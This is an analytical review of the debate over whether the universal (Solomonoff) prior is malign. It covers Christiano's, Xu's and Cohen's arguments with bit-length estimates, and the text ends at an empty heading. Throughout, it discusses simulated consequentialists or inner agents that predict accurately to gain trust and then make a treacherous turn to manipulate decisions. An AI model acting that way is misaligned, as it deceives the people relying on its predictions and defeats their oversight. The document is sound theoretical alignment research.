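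Most of his remaining doubt was about motive. He thought almost no one would act on the true universal prior, except perhaps an AI that reasoned about it abstractly and naively. If the reasoners expect nobody to use the prior, it is unclear why they would put much effort into manipulating it, though a few might do so by mistake. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raised this doubt again in 2024 for a more specific reason, that the prior is uncomputable.

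### When the program starts to read

A reader of Mikulik's post questioned whether simulated civilisations have unlimited time to think. The program must specify when to start reading its output channel. If it has to wait until life has evolved and worked out the theory of the universal prior, writing down the waiting time might take a huge number of bits. An arbitrary number near $10^{60}$, for instance, takes about 200 bits.

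The reader then found a way around this. The program could monitor one location and start reading only after a particular trigger sequence appears there. If the sequence is unlikely to occur naturally, the civilisation can write it whenever it is ready.

Random noise produces any given sequence of $k$ bits about once in every $2^k$ positions, so a trigger has to be about 200 bits long to avoid a false start during $10^{60}$ steps of noise. An arbitrary string of that length would save nothing, but "200 ones in a row" is just as rare in random noise and takes far fewer bits to describe. This trigger works less well in a universe where cells often freeze in one state, because long runs of ones would then occur naturally.

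Another reader pointed out that the intended generator needs a starting time too. Picking out one second in the roughly 14 billion years since the Big Bang takes about 59 bits, and any trick that shortens this for the camera also works for a program that simulates another universe. The civilisation has more freedom, because its program can read the channel at any interval that is easy to compute, leaving as much time as necessary between outputs. As with X4vier's first objection, the added length applies to both sides, and the civilisation may be able to reduce its share further.

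### Whether importance has a short description

The longest exchange under Mikulik's post was about targeting. A critic argued that a program containing a deceptive agent has to specify both the agent's ability to plan and the string it targets. Specifying the target should take as many bits as specifying $S$ directly, so including the agent would only make the program longer.

Christiano answered, as in 2016, that the program specifies neither the agent nor its target. It describes a universe that can support life, as the intended generator also must, and the agents who evolve there choose at random among the strings they want to influence. If one string in a quadrillion is important, he said, they save the logarithm of a quadrillion, which is

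$$\log_2 10^{15} = 15 \times \log_2 10 \approx 50 \text{ bits.}$$

Suppose there are $10^{18}$ streams in our universe that a program might read, and that 1000 of them matter. The intended generator needs about 60 bits to pick one stream out of the whole collection, while the consequentialists need only 10 to pick one of the thousand that matter, which accounts for the 50-bit difference.

The critic replied that if predicting $S$ is useful to many people, there should be a simple reason, which should also give a short way of computing $S$ without any agents. In the critic's view, a process that takes many bits to specify occurs rarely, so predicting it is seldom useful. Christiano disagreed, saying that a camera a robot relies on for its decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, but is more important.

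He asked for the length in bits, $d$, of the shortest description of the property "people's predictions about this string, using the universal prior, are very important". A program without agents can add this description to the laws of physics and save 50 bits on location, for a net gain of $50-d$. To beat the consequentialists, the description must also take fewer bits than specifying some feature of a rich universe that life can control, plus a few bits for the chance that life chooses to control that feature. Christiano thought this relatively unlikely but possible. He said that the whole matter depends on the constants, but neither of them estimated $d$.

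The critic's argument holds for some strings. A table of prime numbers is useful and has a short program, so consequentialists have little room to compete. A camera feed is different because its importance depends on who is watching, which the laws of physics don't specify.

### The language of the prior

Any description of "using the universal prior" must also specify a reference machine. Christiano warned in the same thread that a rival program that spelled out its prior in full would already have lost, because it might have to choose among so many languages. In 2020 interstice named this part of the anthropic update the lexical update, which is the advantage consequentialists gain by aiming only at people who use the version of the prior in which the consequentialists have weight.

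The machine $U'$ that we use for our prior may differ from a machine $U$ in which our own physics has a short description, because people choose a programming language for their own reasons. The consequentialists with the most weight in our prior live in universes with short descriptions in $U'$, and they may also place more value on other universes with short descriptions in $U'$. Our universe might then seem unimportant to them. interstice worried that they would incur two penalties, one for adopting a notion of importance that matches ours and another for locating our world.

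Christiano replied, tentatively, by writing out what each side pays. The consequentialists choose worlds according to their weight in $U'$ and correctly guess that the people they want to influence use $U'$, so the probability that they pick us is

$$U'(\text{our world}) \times P(\text{us} \mid \text{someone predicts with } U').$$

A hypothesis that specifies us directly also starts from $U'(\text{our world})$, because our prior uses $U'$ too. Before it reaches the last factor, it has to narrow our world down to someone who makes important predictions, and then to someone who makes them with $U'$. If one place in a quadrillion has someone who makes important predictions, and one in a thousand of those predictors uses $U'$, the direct hypothesis needs 50 extra bits for importance and another 10 for language.

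This persuaded interstice, who restated it with an importance function $Q(X,Y)$. The function lists every place where people use machine $Y$ for their universal prior, weighted by the effect of each place on universes that are short in machine $X$. Write $K_{U'}$ for description length in $U'$, and assume that a short program computes $Q$. The direct hypothesis has to supply both machines and then locate us in the list, which takes

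$$K_{U'}(U) + K_{U'}(U') + K_{U'}(\text{us} \mid Q(U,U'))$$

bits. The consequentialists need the first term, to make them care about universes that are short in $U$, and the last, to locate us. They skip the middle term, because they can infer $U'$ from the fact that their own universe is short in it. They therefore save $K_{U'}(U')$, the length of an interpreter for $U'$ written in $U'$ itself.

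The lexical update is largely a new name for a step in the 2016 post, but the new notation shows how much the step must save. The saving must be at least the number of bits the consequentialist hypothesis needs to specify a universe and an output channel, minus the bits the direct hypothesis uses to compute $Q$. This restates Christiano's earlier claim that an interpreter takes longer to specify than the simplest inhabited universe, with a separate term for each part.

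The two calculations also measure the saving differently. A direct hypothesis doesn't have to describe $U'$. It can ignore language, in which case most of the predictors it picks out will be using some other machine. In the example above, the penalty for this is 10 bits, even if an interpreter for $U'$ would take 200. The lexical update therefore saves at most the smaller of the two numbers, and it saves very little if most people who use a universal prior choose the same machine.

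## Mark Xu's 2020 restatement and the first comments on it

In October 2020 Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, retold the argument for readers who hadn't followed it since 2016. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* draws on Christiano's post, a later clarification and a set of counter-arguments, and Xu writes that very little of it is original beyond the examples. One reader commented that it would immediately become the standard resource on the topic.

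Xu kept Christiano's simple universes, the consequentialists who evolve in them, their guesses about the output channel, and the anthropic update, including the part that comes from the choice of language. He added an invented programming language, estimates in bytes, and five objections with replies. He dropped the argument about log scores, and he doesn't discuss the rival program that makes the anthropic update without agents. His conclusion is also weaker. Christiano thought consequentialists were probably the largest part of the prior in important cases, while Xu thinks it quite likely that they control "a non-trivial fraction" of it.

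### Why the shortest program may take a detour

Xu's invented language, python^10, deletes every letter and digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer has typed it ten times in a row. It reduces each run of ten to a single copy, then runs the result as ordinary Python. A program that prints "Hello, world!" needs ten copies of each letter in the command `print`, so it is 67 characters long.

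Python also has a command, `exec`, that runs quoted text as a program. The deletion rule doesn't apply to that text, so a programmer can type each letter of `exec` ten times and then write normal Python inside the quotation marks. This version is 66 characters long, one fewer than the direct version.

The gap widens for longer programs. If a Python program has $n$ letters and digits outside quotation marks and $m$ other characters, the direct version takes $10n+m$ characters and the `exec` version takes about $n+m+44$. The `exec` version is shorter whenever $n$ is at least 5. With 1000 letters and few other characters, the direct version is nearly ten times as long.

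If python^10 had security features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them, because nearly all of those programs would use `exec`. Without `exec`, the shortest way to write a sufficiently complicated program would be to write an interpreter for a better language first. In Xu's argument, a simulated universe of consequentialists plays the role of `exec`. It adds a fixed length to the program, and whoever chose the language doesn't control what happens inside it.

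The example may make the detour look more attractive than it is. In python^10, the detour saves nine characters on every letter, so it always shortens a long enough program. The consequentialists save bits mainly on locating the data stream, which a program has to do only once. Their saving is therefore limited no matter how long the recording is, and it shortens the program overall only if that limit exceeds the length they add.

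### Four ways to predict a typist

Xu then asks which program best predicts what a person will type next, and lists four candidates:

1. Simulate the person and their immediate surroundings.
2. Simulate the whole Earth and check what that person types.
3. Simulate the universe from the beginning of time and check what that person types.
4. Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and print what the person types in their simulation.

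Xu thinks the third program may well be the shortest of the first three, even though it needs more bits to find the person than the first, which is already built around them. The universe probably had simpler initial conditions than the Earth did, and the prior doesn't penalise the extra running time. But he still expects the instruction "pick out the typing" to be very complicated.

A commenter objected that this seems to break the conservation of information in quantum mechanics, since the early universe can't contain less information than the Earth that came from it. Another suggested it would be better to say that the simplest way to specify the early Earth is to specify the early universe, the laws of physics and the Earth's location. The objector accepted this, because the prior depends on the length of a description, not on physical information.

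The fourth program simulates the other universe and finds the person in a simulation that its inhabitants run. If that universe is much simpler than ours, this may take fewer bits than simulating ours directly. The inhabitants could then alter their simulation to change our predictions.

This passage confused a reader, who didn't see how predicting people leads to controlling them and suggested two explanations. Perhaps we should think of ourselves as partly existing in the other universe, whose inhabitants can continue the simulation as they like. Or the inhabitants might predict accurately until we trust them and then make a treacherous turn, though the reader would have expected Xu to discuss that. Someone replied that both explanations are possible. The first follows from UDASSA, a theory that uses the universal prior to measure how likely an observer is to be in a given situation. The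 second applies if one trusts the prior for some other reason.

Xu mentions the strategy of predicting well and then exerting malign influence only while answering an objection, whereas Christiano had made it a separate premise. Without that premise, readers learn how the consequentialists gain weight but not why their predictions would ever be false.

### Sixteen bytes for a universe

Christiano had guessed that Turing machines with two to four states could produce life. Xu instead estimates the length of a program that runs Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive.

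Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have implemented the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the smallest figure because the consequentialists can concentrate on users whose language can specify the consequentialists' universe with a short program. He then lowers it to 4 bytes on the advice of a friend who wrote the 96-byte version and thinks the 6-byte program contains only about 4 bytes of information.

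The program also needs a starting pattern. The smallest pattern that grows forever has 10 live cells, and a variant of the game called HighLife has a pattern of 12 cells that copies itself. Xu guesses from this that an 8-by-8 square can hold a pattern that leads to intelligent life. Specifying its 64 cells takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes. He allows 2 more bytes for the output channel, a rule like "read this cell every so many steps", where the step count can be whichever large number is easiest to describe.

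These parts add up to 14 bytes, and Xu puts the total at "maybe 16". He gives a range of 10 to 1000 bytes, or 80 to 8000 bits.

The 64 bits for the starting pattern are the weakest part of the estimate. Endless growth and self-copying fall far short of intelligence, and nobody has shown that any 8-by-8 pattern on an empty grid leads to life. But 64 bits could also be too many. If one pattern in a thousand led to consequentialists, the programs containing those patterns would together have a thousandth of the weight of all the patterns, so the starting state would in effect take about 10 bits.

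The choice of language matters about as much. If a user's language needs 96 bytes to describe the Game of Life, the total is 106 bytes, or about 850 bits. Consequentialists in the Game of Life would ignore that user, but other consequentialists might live in a universe with a short description in the user's language.

### Thirty or forty bits of savings

Xu also puts numbers on the anthropic update. The consequentialists care only about users whose reference machine gives their universe a large weight, and he guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine. Of the decisions that people there make with the prior, he says that perhaps one in a thousand is important. By ignoring all the rest, the consequentialists gain a factor of between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$. In bits, this is

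$$\log_2 10^{9} \approx 30 \quad\text{to}\quad \log_2 10^{12} \approx 40.$$

Xu uses the figures "a million to a billion" for the share of universes with a suitable language, whereas Christiano uses them in his post for the combined prior weight of the consequentialists.

Xu never subtracts the bits saved by the update from the bits needed to specify the consequentialists. At 16 bytes, specifying them takes 128 bits, so an update of 30 to 40 bits leaves them 88 to 98 bits short. At the top of his range they are nearly 8000 bits short. Christiano's example of one important string in a quadrillion would raise the update to 70 or 80 bits, which just covers the bottom of the range. For the argument to succeed, the intended generator must need bits for something else that the consequentialists get with fewer bits.

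One such item is the number of bits needed to specify an inhabited world. The intended generator has to specify our physics from among all programs, most of which simulate nothing alive. The consequentialists need bits to specify their own universe, but can then restrict their choice to inhabited ones. Suppose the Game of Life and its starting pattern take 96 bits, and that inhabited universes as a group have a weight of about $2^{-96}$. Ignoring uninhabited programs then saves the consequentialists 96 bits, assuming that they otherwise choose among worlds in proportion to their prior weight, as Christiano had suggested to interstice. With the 30 to 40 bits from the anthropic update, they save 126 to 136 bits in total and use 128, so the two sides are about equal.

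Xu's wide range matters less than it seems to, because if every inhabited universe took more bits to specify, both of the explanations being compared would become longer.

The intended generator also needs a bridge rule from its physics to the recorded bits. The consequentialists can work out this rule by thinking, so their program doesn't have to contain it. Hutter's figure of 111 bits for locating one person leaves out the code for this rule. If that code takes 100 bytes, or 800 bits, the consequentialists in the example above easily outweigh the intended generator. Xu calls picking out the typing "a very complicated procedure" but doesn't estimate its length, which, given his other figures, probably decides the outcome.

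He describes his argument as "closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim", since one simple universe of consequentialists who want to influence us is enough. He therefore does not have to show that most civilisations would join in. The one universe still has to be simple, but only relative to the other programs that predict equally well.

### The disputed megabyte

Xu argues that when people use the prior for an important decision, their data show that they are using it, that the decision is important, and which reference machine they use. Few programs produce data with all three features, and Xu thinks it reasonable to put this information at a megabyte or more, while admitting to some "cart-horse issues". On this estimate, any program that produces such data must be at least a million bytes long. Specifying a universe of consequentialists takes at most 1000 of those bytes, which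 leaves almost a million to specify features that make its inhabitants more likely to care about this particular decision.

A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* replied that this is the wrong comparison, because the consequentialists compete with the true explanation of the data, which specifies our universe and where to find the data in it. In an orderly universe, that explanation is much shorter than the raw data, which is the reason to use Solomonoff induction.

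Xu answered that he had meant a megabyte after compression, so that the shortest program that prints the data is itself a megabyte long, although the post says "raw information". He also rejected the idea of a competition. He compared it to making the `exec` version of the hello-world program compete with the `print` version, and said that his 10 to 1000 bytes estimated the length of `exec`.

The comparison still fails after the clarification. If the shortest program for the data takes a megabyte, the intended generator takes at least a megabyte too. Much of that length would record chance events that no law predicts, and the consequentialists have to match those events as well, so that part cancels. The programs in the python^10 example also still compete on length. The version with `exec` is only one character shorter than the direct one, and it would lose if its name were one letter longer.

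The same commenter saw two possible advantages for the consequentialists. They can find the data without using extra bits because the decision is important, and the commenter agreed that this would be malign. They might also value our universe for its own sake, perhaps because it contains life. But if that saved more bits than it takes to specify their own universe, the commenter thought it would be an argument that we live in a simulation. Xu replied that he was taking no position on this and claiming only that someone could simulate our universe.

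### Five objections and Xu's replies

The first objection in the post extends X4vier's point about output channels. The simplest channels may start too early for the consequentialists to control, and they may also be too far away, as most of our universe is for us. Xu repeats Christiano's reply that the intended generator has to use an awkward channel too, and adds that some enormous starting times have short descriptions. This answers the timing problem well. Distance is also a limited problem, because the consequentialists' loss grows only logarithmically as the share of channels they can reach shrinks. If they can reach one in a million of the simplest channels, they lose 20 bits. They can still come out ahead if the bridge rule is as long as Xu suspects, but not if the two sides are nearly equal without that loss.

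Speed is a separate problem, because a simple program might read a cell at every step, and nobody inside the Game of Life could simulate the Earth fast enough to keep up. Xu answers that the consequentialists can finish the simulation first, store the results and broadcast them later. He concedes that physics may not let them set a cell to any value they want at every step, and says that they would then use the simplest channel they can control. This reply holds up, because a program that reads the cell every 30 steps instead needs only a few more bits to specify the number 30.

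Xu is more tentative about the computational burden, which X4vier had also raised. He calls it an empirical question whether the influence is worth the computation. Like Christiano, he says that the amount of computation needed is relatively fixed and that some civilisations have far more computing power than others. But only the search for users takes a fixed amount, and Xu accepts, as Christiano had, that data dependent on precise history would require more. The existence claim is his best support, since the argument can hold even if most civilisations decide against the project.

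One objection is that a predictor that is right for the first $N$ bits and then turns malign seems to need a longer program than one that stays right, because it has to specify $N$ and the change of behaviour. Xu replies that the program contains only a universe and an output channel, and that the universe's inhabitants decide for themselves when to deceive. This is his most convincing reply. It shows that a treacherous turn adds no length to the consequentialists' program, but it doesn't show that the program is as short as the intended generator. It also means that honest and deceptive consequentialists have programs of the same length, so we can't tell from program length which group has more weight.

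The last objection is that consequentialists with different aims would cancel each other out and, foreseeing this, wouldn't bother to try. Xu thinks one simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior, because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length. Different civilisations may also care about different decisions. Even if consequentialists in 100 equally strong universes wanted different outcomes from the same decision, each group could act with 1% probability, which he says would give each a hundredth of the resources on average.

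If they choose independently, they get less than that. The probability that exactly one of the hundred acts is $0.99^{99}$, or about 37%. The probability that none acts is similar, and in the remaining cases two or more collide. Each also has a reason to cheat by acting every time. Xu answers with functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. He also suggests acausal trade, the cooperation without communication that Christiano had expected. It is uncertain whether the hundred would do either.

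But the objection doesn't show that the inductor would predict accurately. Suppose the correct forecast is a 99% chance of a 1, and two equally strong groups of consequentialists hold nearly all the weight, one printing 0 and the other 1. Their influence cancels, so the inductor predicts 50%.

### Priors that might resist

In an addendum labelled as speculation, Xu considers several things that might make the problem smaller or larger. One is a speed prior, which penalises each program by the logarithm of its running time. The penalty would be about 200 bits for a program simulating a universe that runs for $10^{60}$ steps before its inhabitants send anything, which is more than Xu's total estimate for the consequentialists. The intended generator would also incur a large penalty if it simulates our universe from the beginning. Xu also cites an argument by Evan Hubinger that fast programs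 may still be malign. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a neural network and then run it, and requiring a fast network could lengthen the search by more time than it saves. The fastest program overall might therefore contain a slower network, with spare computation that could serve other aims.

A commenter thought that penalising time, memory and length together would mostly defeat the argument. Xu replied that such penalties affect every hypothesis, and that he saw no reason why universes with consequentialists should be penalised more. The commenter answered that efficiency matters most in practical AI, so the case without resource limits hardly matters. Another commenter estimated that even if one atom could check a program in the shortest physically meaningful time, a direct search could test only about $10^{250}$ programs before the universe ran down, which covers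 lengths up to roughly 800 bits. Xu's 128-bit universe falls within this limit, but a search that gives each program a single instant would not run any of them long enough for life to evolve.

Users might also randomise the prior by letting precise historical data determine the reference machine. Consequentialists who couldn't simulate that history wouldn't know which machine to target. On Xu's figures, they would lose the 20 to 30 bits that come from language but keep the 10 that come from importance. He notes that this fails if consequentialists in some universes can simulate the history with little computation, or if they cooperate across universes to cover all the machines.

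Xu says that other civilisations may reason as we do. If everyone avoids the prior because it might be malign, nobody has a reason to manipulate it. This symmetry breaks down if some users don't see the danger. For instance, a universe might have so much computing power that people start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as they discover it.

Consequentialists who take over one universe might also use it to take over others, recursively. Xu can't decide whether this matters a great deal or not at all. Since the penalty for length is exponential, doubling the consequentialists' weight would gain them only one bit.

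Xu thinks the argument may be irrelevant in practice because the prior is hard to compute, but he points to Christiano's 2020 worry that neural networks have an implicit prior with a similar flaw. An agent inside such a system might work out a better prior than the system's own, predict well because of it, and then generalise in ways nobody intended.

### Motive and direction

Several readers questioned what the consequentialists want. One didn't see why they would care about our universe, since he himself had preferences and didn't really care about other universes. Someone answered that filling another universe with people living happy lives would be worth doing. The reader replied that even an altruist would give it a low priority, because influencing the prior is a very indirect way to help people one knows very little about. The best motive he could find was selfish, since changing our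 universe might change the simulation of theirs.

Xu agreed that other universes were not high on his own list of priorities, but said they were still on it. He expected beings who control most of their universe to get around to most of the things on their lists. This is plausible for wants that can be satisfied, but a civilisation that wants as many happy people as possible would never finish the first item on its list, since every spare star could support more of them. It would spend resources on influencing the prior only if they did more good there than at home, which is the calculation X4vier had asked about in 2018.

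Another reader asked how the consequentialists would know which way to influence the inductor's predictions. They can't tell, the reader argued, what question the inductor is being used to answer, how it will interpret their bits, or which universe it is in. Many users may be running the same program, and each would call for a different manipulation. The reader thought their behaviour sounded "less like malign and more like blindly mischievous".

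The answer in the thread was that they can reason about the situations in which people use the prior and choose one at random if there are several, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of gaining the resources is better than none. The reader accepted the random choice but still wondered how they would decide exactly what to write.

Christiano's 2016 procedure supplies the missing step, because the consequentialists write out the entire data stream of the user they have picked. Any other user's inductor discards the program when the opening bits don't match that user's data, so a message meant for one user can't mislead another. The consequentialists try to influence their chosen user later in the stream, and they can tailor that attempt to a decision they have already studied.

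### Veedrac's objection

Another commenter, Veedrac, thought the argument was wrong but had trouble explaining why, and listed five reasons. The most important, in Veedrac's view, was that small worlds have limited capacity but are supposed to manipulate many others. Their inhabitants would run out of capacity if they simulated a great number of targets in the hope of influencing as many as possible. If they chose their targets more carefully, the limits of naturally evolved agents would restrict how complicated a target they could pick out. Veedrac thought the simplest program that finds our world would more likely contain a powerful search procedure than a rational agent.

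This is the same limit on weight that applies to Christiano's version, where the consequentialists have to divide their weight among all the important streams. They can't escape it by thinking harder or building more transmitters, because the weight of their program is fixed. On Xu's figure of 128 bits, they would beat an intended generator of 200 bits only if there were fewer than $2^{72}$ users. Xu estimates what fraction of universes and decisions matter, but not how many users there are. The search procedure that Veedrac prefers is close to the rival without agents that Christiano considered in 2016, which Xu doesn't address.

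Veedrac's other reasons are less forceful. Veedrac argues that the inductor should condition on all its observations, which makes it harder for a simple program to interfere. This is a problem for consequentialists whose simulations are coarse, but a program has to reproduce the same observations whether or not it contains agents. Veedrac also argues that an accurate simulation of a person up to some moment implies that nobody has interfered before then, so most would-be manipulators will miss that moment. That would follow if they interfered at random moments, but Christiano's consequentialists look for an important decision and predict accurately until it arrives. The fourth reason, that computing power is nearly always better used to pursue one's preferences directly, repeats X4vier's doubt.

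In the last reason, Veedrac accepts Xu's conclusion but denies that it reveals a fault in the prior. Veedrac argues that if the simplest program that contains your predictions is an attempt to manipulate you, then the simplest program that contains you is probably being manipulated too. Another commenter similarly read the post less as a claim that the prior is malign than as a claim that reality is. This commenter thought the right response was to keep the prior and build agents that cope well with possibly living in a simulation run by manipulators.

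This defence depends on what the prior is for. If it measures how likely we are to be in each situation, as in UDASSA, a large weight on manipulated simulations is a reason to think that we are in one, and the inductor's strange forecasts may come true. But someone who uses the prior only to make forecasts may live in an ordinary universe that nobody is simulating, where the predictions that the consequentialists distort are false.

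## The 2021 exchange between Cohen and Christiano

In 2021 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, answered Christiano's 2016 post almost paragraph by paragraph. He argued that consequentialists do not hold most of the universal prior's weight. Earlier texts had defined the output channel only loosely, for example as reading one cell every so many steps. Cohen described a machine with a separate output tape and asked what anyone living inside the machine could learn about that tape. His reply came closest, of those to the 2016 post, to making the argument exact. Christiano responded in the comments. *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*, a page on the forum LessWrong, lists Cohen's side of the discussion with many of Christiano's answers.

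### A tape that nobody inside can read

Cohen's Turing machine has a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape and several work tapes. It moves in only one direction along the input and output tapes, but on the work tapes it can read, write and move both ways. Its instruction table has one entry for each combination of the machine's state and the symbols under its reading heads.

If the input is a random string of bits, each table defines a probability distribution over outputs. Cohen treats the universal prior as a weighted average of these distributions. All the tables with $n$ states together get the weight

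$$w(n)=\frac{6}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

and divide it equally. (The constant makes the weights add up to one, because the sum of $1/n^2$ over all $n$ is $\pi^2/6$.) The ten-state machines, for example, share about 0.6% of the prior.

Any life would evolve on the work tapes. The inhabitants can't see the output tape, because nothing on it affects the work tapes. They can't work out the output rule from their physics either, because the output instructions are a separate part of the machine's table. Swapping "write 0" and "write 1" throughout those instructions gives another machine with the same weight and exactly the same inhabitants.

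In the comments, Cohen gave the example of a machine with ten states, two symbols, one input tape and two work tapes. The three tapes can show eight combinations of symbols, so the machine's table has 80 entries. In each entry the machine can write a 0, write a 1 or leave the output tape alone, which makes $3^{80}$ possible output rules, or about $2^{127}$, for the same physics. Inhabitants who understood their physics perfectly would still have no reason to prefer one of these rules to another. Cohen called this an impossibility result, since intelligence doesn't help anyone guess something they have no evidence about.

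He also doubted that the simplest regions of a universe are good places for a civilisation to write its output. A civilisation can affect an inductor only if its machine has a lot of weight after the data come in, so it may as well assume that it does. In that case, its machine is probably one of the simplest that print those data. But if the bits came from some simple region, a much simpler machine could have printed them without simulating the rest of the universe. The output more likely depends on the complicated parts of the world, which are hard to change. If one inhabitant in a thousand cared about the prior, the other 999 would have to let that one reshape things they value.

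The best plan Cohen could think of was to make his own world develop the way he wanted outsiders to believe theirs would. He would try to show that virtue pays and that nuclear waste is easy to store cheaply, in case anyone was watching. He thought this was very unlikely to work.

### Christiano's story about our future

Christiano said his 2016 post had been pretty unclear, and he retold its argument as a story about our distant descendants. They spread through the universe and discover that a Turing machine with 22 states describes all of their physics. With one tape and two symbols, specifying one such machine takes about 284 bits, far more than for the machines with two to four states in the 2016 post. But Christiano chose 22 states to make the story vivid, and he doubted that a Turing machine is the simplest description of our physics.

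By then our descendants have simulated astronomical numbers of other civilisations. They know that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define Solomonoff induction. They see nothing profound in Turing machines, so they take the simple physics of their own universe as a clue that they may exist mainly in the reasoning of someone thinking about the universal prior. They devote a tiny fraction of their resources to the possibility, which still amounts to a billion billion years of work. As in the 2016 post, they look for important users of a prior that favours their universe. They also study how those users connect the prior to their sensors.

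Our descendants also list the ways their machine might produce output. Most are beyond their control, because a machine that produced output in those ways would already have printed a great many bits. But some machines start printing very late, or only under conditions that never occur naturally and that our descendants can create. They send their message by every means that takes few resources. They run experiments at unprecedented energies, arrange matter in star-sized clumps and build vast numbers of cameras, but never find out whether any of it worked.

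Christiano acknowledged that the 2016 post had overemphasised simple locations when discussing output channels. In the story, the civilisation relies instead on having many varied methods, each of which works in only a tiny fraction of the machines that contain the civilisation.

### Confusing zeros with ones

Christiano agreed that the inhabitants can't know the output rule. But he pointed out that the symmetry between 0 and 1 also halves the weight of the intended generator, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

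Cohen then asked whether a civilisation that only wants the next bit to be 1 would assign the same expected value to all its actions, since it can't tell which of them lead to a 1. Christiano answered that it would not, because the civilisation writes the whole data stream, not only the last bit. Suppose the inductor has seen 0110 and the civilisation wants it to predict a 1 next. The civilisation writes 01101. A machine that swaps the two symbols prints 10010, and the inductor has already discarded that machine because its output disagrees with the data from the first bit. Swapping the symbols can't change only the last bit and produce 01100. A wrong guess about the code therefore reduces the civilisation's weight but doesn't make it push the prediction the wrong way.

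Cohen agreed completely about the case where the civilisation knows that its machine has already printed 0110, and asked about the case where it doesn't know. Christiano's civilisation doesn't need to know this, because it writes the opening bits itself. Christiano conceded that no civilisation could change how often strings in Cohen's prior begin with a 1, or any other property that swapping the symbols reverses.

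Cohen later gave up part of the impossibility result. A machine's output tends to be simple relative to the world on its work tapes. So if the inhabitants write a particular 1000-bit string somewhere, they make the output more likely to contain it. He wrote that he had not been quite right to describe their situation as one of maximum uncertainty. But he still thought their influence over the output would be slight and very imprecise, however clever they were.

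### A camera compared with a beacon

A slight influence may be enough if the competing program has even less weight. Christiano pointed out that none of Cohen's $3^{80}$ output rules reads a camera. If our physics were the Game of Life, one of those rules might print a 0 whenever a cell has three live neighbours. A recording on a hard drive would be a jumble of cells moving through space, and a machine would need many more states to find and decode it. Cohen accepted that some output rules require extra states and others don't.

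Christiano therefore considered all the ways of adding an output rule to a given physics. He supposed that a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of them read one particular camera on Earth, a figure he called arbitrary, and that perhaps $2^{-600}$ read the highest-energy events in the universe. A civilisation that controlled those events would have a lead of 400 bits over the camera. The figures are illustrations, but he gave several reasons for the direction of the difference:

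- The civilisation can put its data in many places, and its weight grows in proportion to their number. A quadrillion copies would add about 50 bits.
- It can encode the data in a single cell over consecutive steps, which is easier to read than a pattern that has meaning only because of the design of a hard drive.
- It can write near the place where its universe began. The share of machines that read a given region has to fall towards zero as the regions get farther away, so the starting region should have more readers than most.
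- It can use many different encodings at the same time.

Christiano found only two considerations that favoured the camera. It comes earlier in history, and it exists in a world where less is going on, so a rule like "find an interesting structure and read it" would reach it more easily. He thought both effects were tiny. He challenged Cohen to describe a rule for printing the camera's bits that was at least as simple as any rule Christiano could find for printing bits that a civilisation controls.

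Cohen didn't offer one. This is a strong reply to his first objection, because the builders of a camera know no more about the output tape than the civilisation does, and they aren't trying to reach it. So the consequentialists might well beat the intended generator, but Cohen thought they had a more serious competitor.

### The update without agents

The competitor is a program that contains no agents and makes the anthropic update directly, which Christiano had considered in 2016. In Cohen's version, a machine samples other machines from the same prior, keeps those that resemble a world where someone uses the prior to make an important decision, and prints what that person would observe.

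Christiano had argued that the interpreter the updated prior needs would make it too long. Cohen replied that consequentialists have much the same overhead. Advanced life can exist only in a universe that supports very general computation, so he expected universes that organise themselves into simple computations to be at least as common as those that organise themselves into simple life. He counted the updated prior as one of these simple computations. Cohen may underrate what agents can do, since a civilisation can deliberately build machinery that a blind process would be unlikely to assemble. He acknowledged that Christiano had thought about the point a great deal and that intuitions could reasonably differ.

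Cohen also argued that the length of the camera's description drops out of this comparison. Let $s$ be the saving from the anthropic update,

$$s=-\log_2 P(\text{a string drawn from the prior feeds an important decision}).$$

If our camera feed takes 200 bits in the original prior and $s$ is 50, it takes 150 bits in the updated prior. The consequentialists and the direct program both print samples from the updated prior, so both need those 150 bits to reach us. They differ only in the number of bits it takes to get the updated prior printed.

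Christiano preferred to count the predictions that the consequentialists want to influence and take the logarithm, which he expected to be rather small. Cohen answered that choosing fewer targets doesn't help them unless we are among those targets. If they cut their list to 1/128 of its length, they save 7 bits on each target, but there is a more than 99% chance that we are no longer on the list. If different civilisations choose different lists, fewer than 1% of them choose us, which cancels the 7-bit saving.

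By this point they agreed that the matter depended on whether the channel that consequentialists control has more weight than a program that picks out an important prediction directly. If it has more, the consequentialists control every important prediction. If it has less, they might take over a few predictions, but Christiano agreed that nobody would need to worry about so small a fraction.

Cohen then estimated a range for the length of each route. Each range is his 50% interval for the estimate he would reach if he spent an hour thinking about it and wrote up his reasoning.

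| What has to be specified | Estimate in bits | Range in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialists emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has not yet started its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess well about an output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to print the updated prior | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to make a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Consequentialist route, total** | **96** | |
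| **Direct program** | **30** | 18–100 |

On these figures the direct program is 66 bits shorter, so it has $2^{66}$ times the weight, or about $7\times10^{19}$. The inductor would make strange but honest predictions. Cohen left out the bits needed to get past trivial programs, such as one that prints only zeros, because they add the same amount to both routes.

The estimates are guesses with wide ranges. The low ends of the first five ranges add up to 47 bits, well below the 100 bits at the top of the range for the direct program. That combination is unlikely if Cohen was right that the ranges are fairly correlated, because if one number were low, the others probably would be too.

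The largest entry is the 40 bits for guessing the output. Christiano asked whether Cohen meant the simplest channel that an advanced civilisation could control with modest resources. Cohen said he might have given only 1 to 5 bits for a channel that the civilisation could control. He was counting channels that it succeeds in controlling, which also requires the machine to read the signals as the civilisation expects. After Christiano's question, he lowered the estimate to 25 bits, with a range of 15 to 60. The total becomes 81 bits, and the direct program's lead falls to 51 bits, a factor of about $2\times10^{15}$.

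### Searching for a beacon

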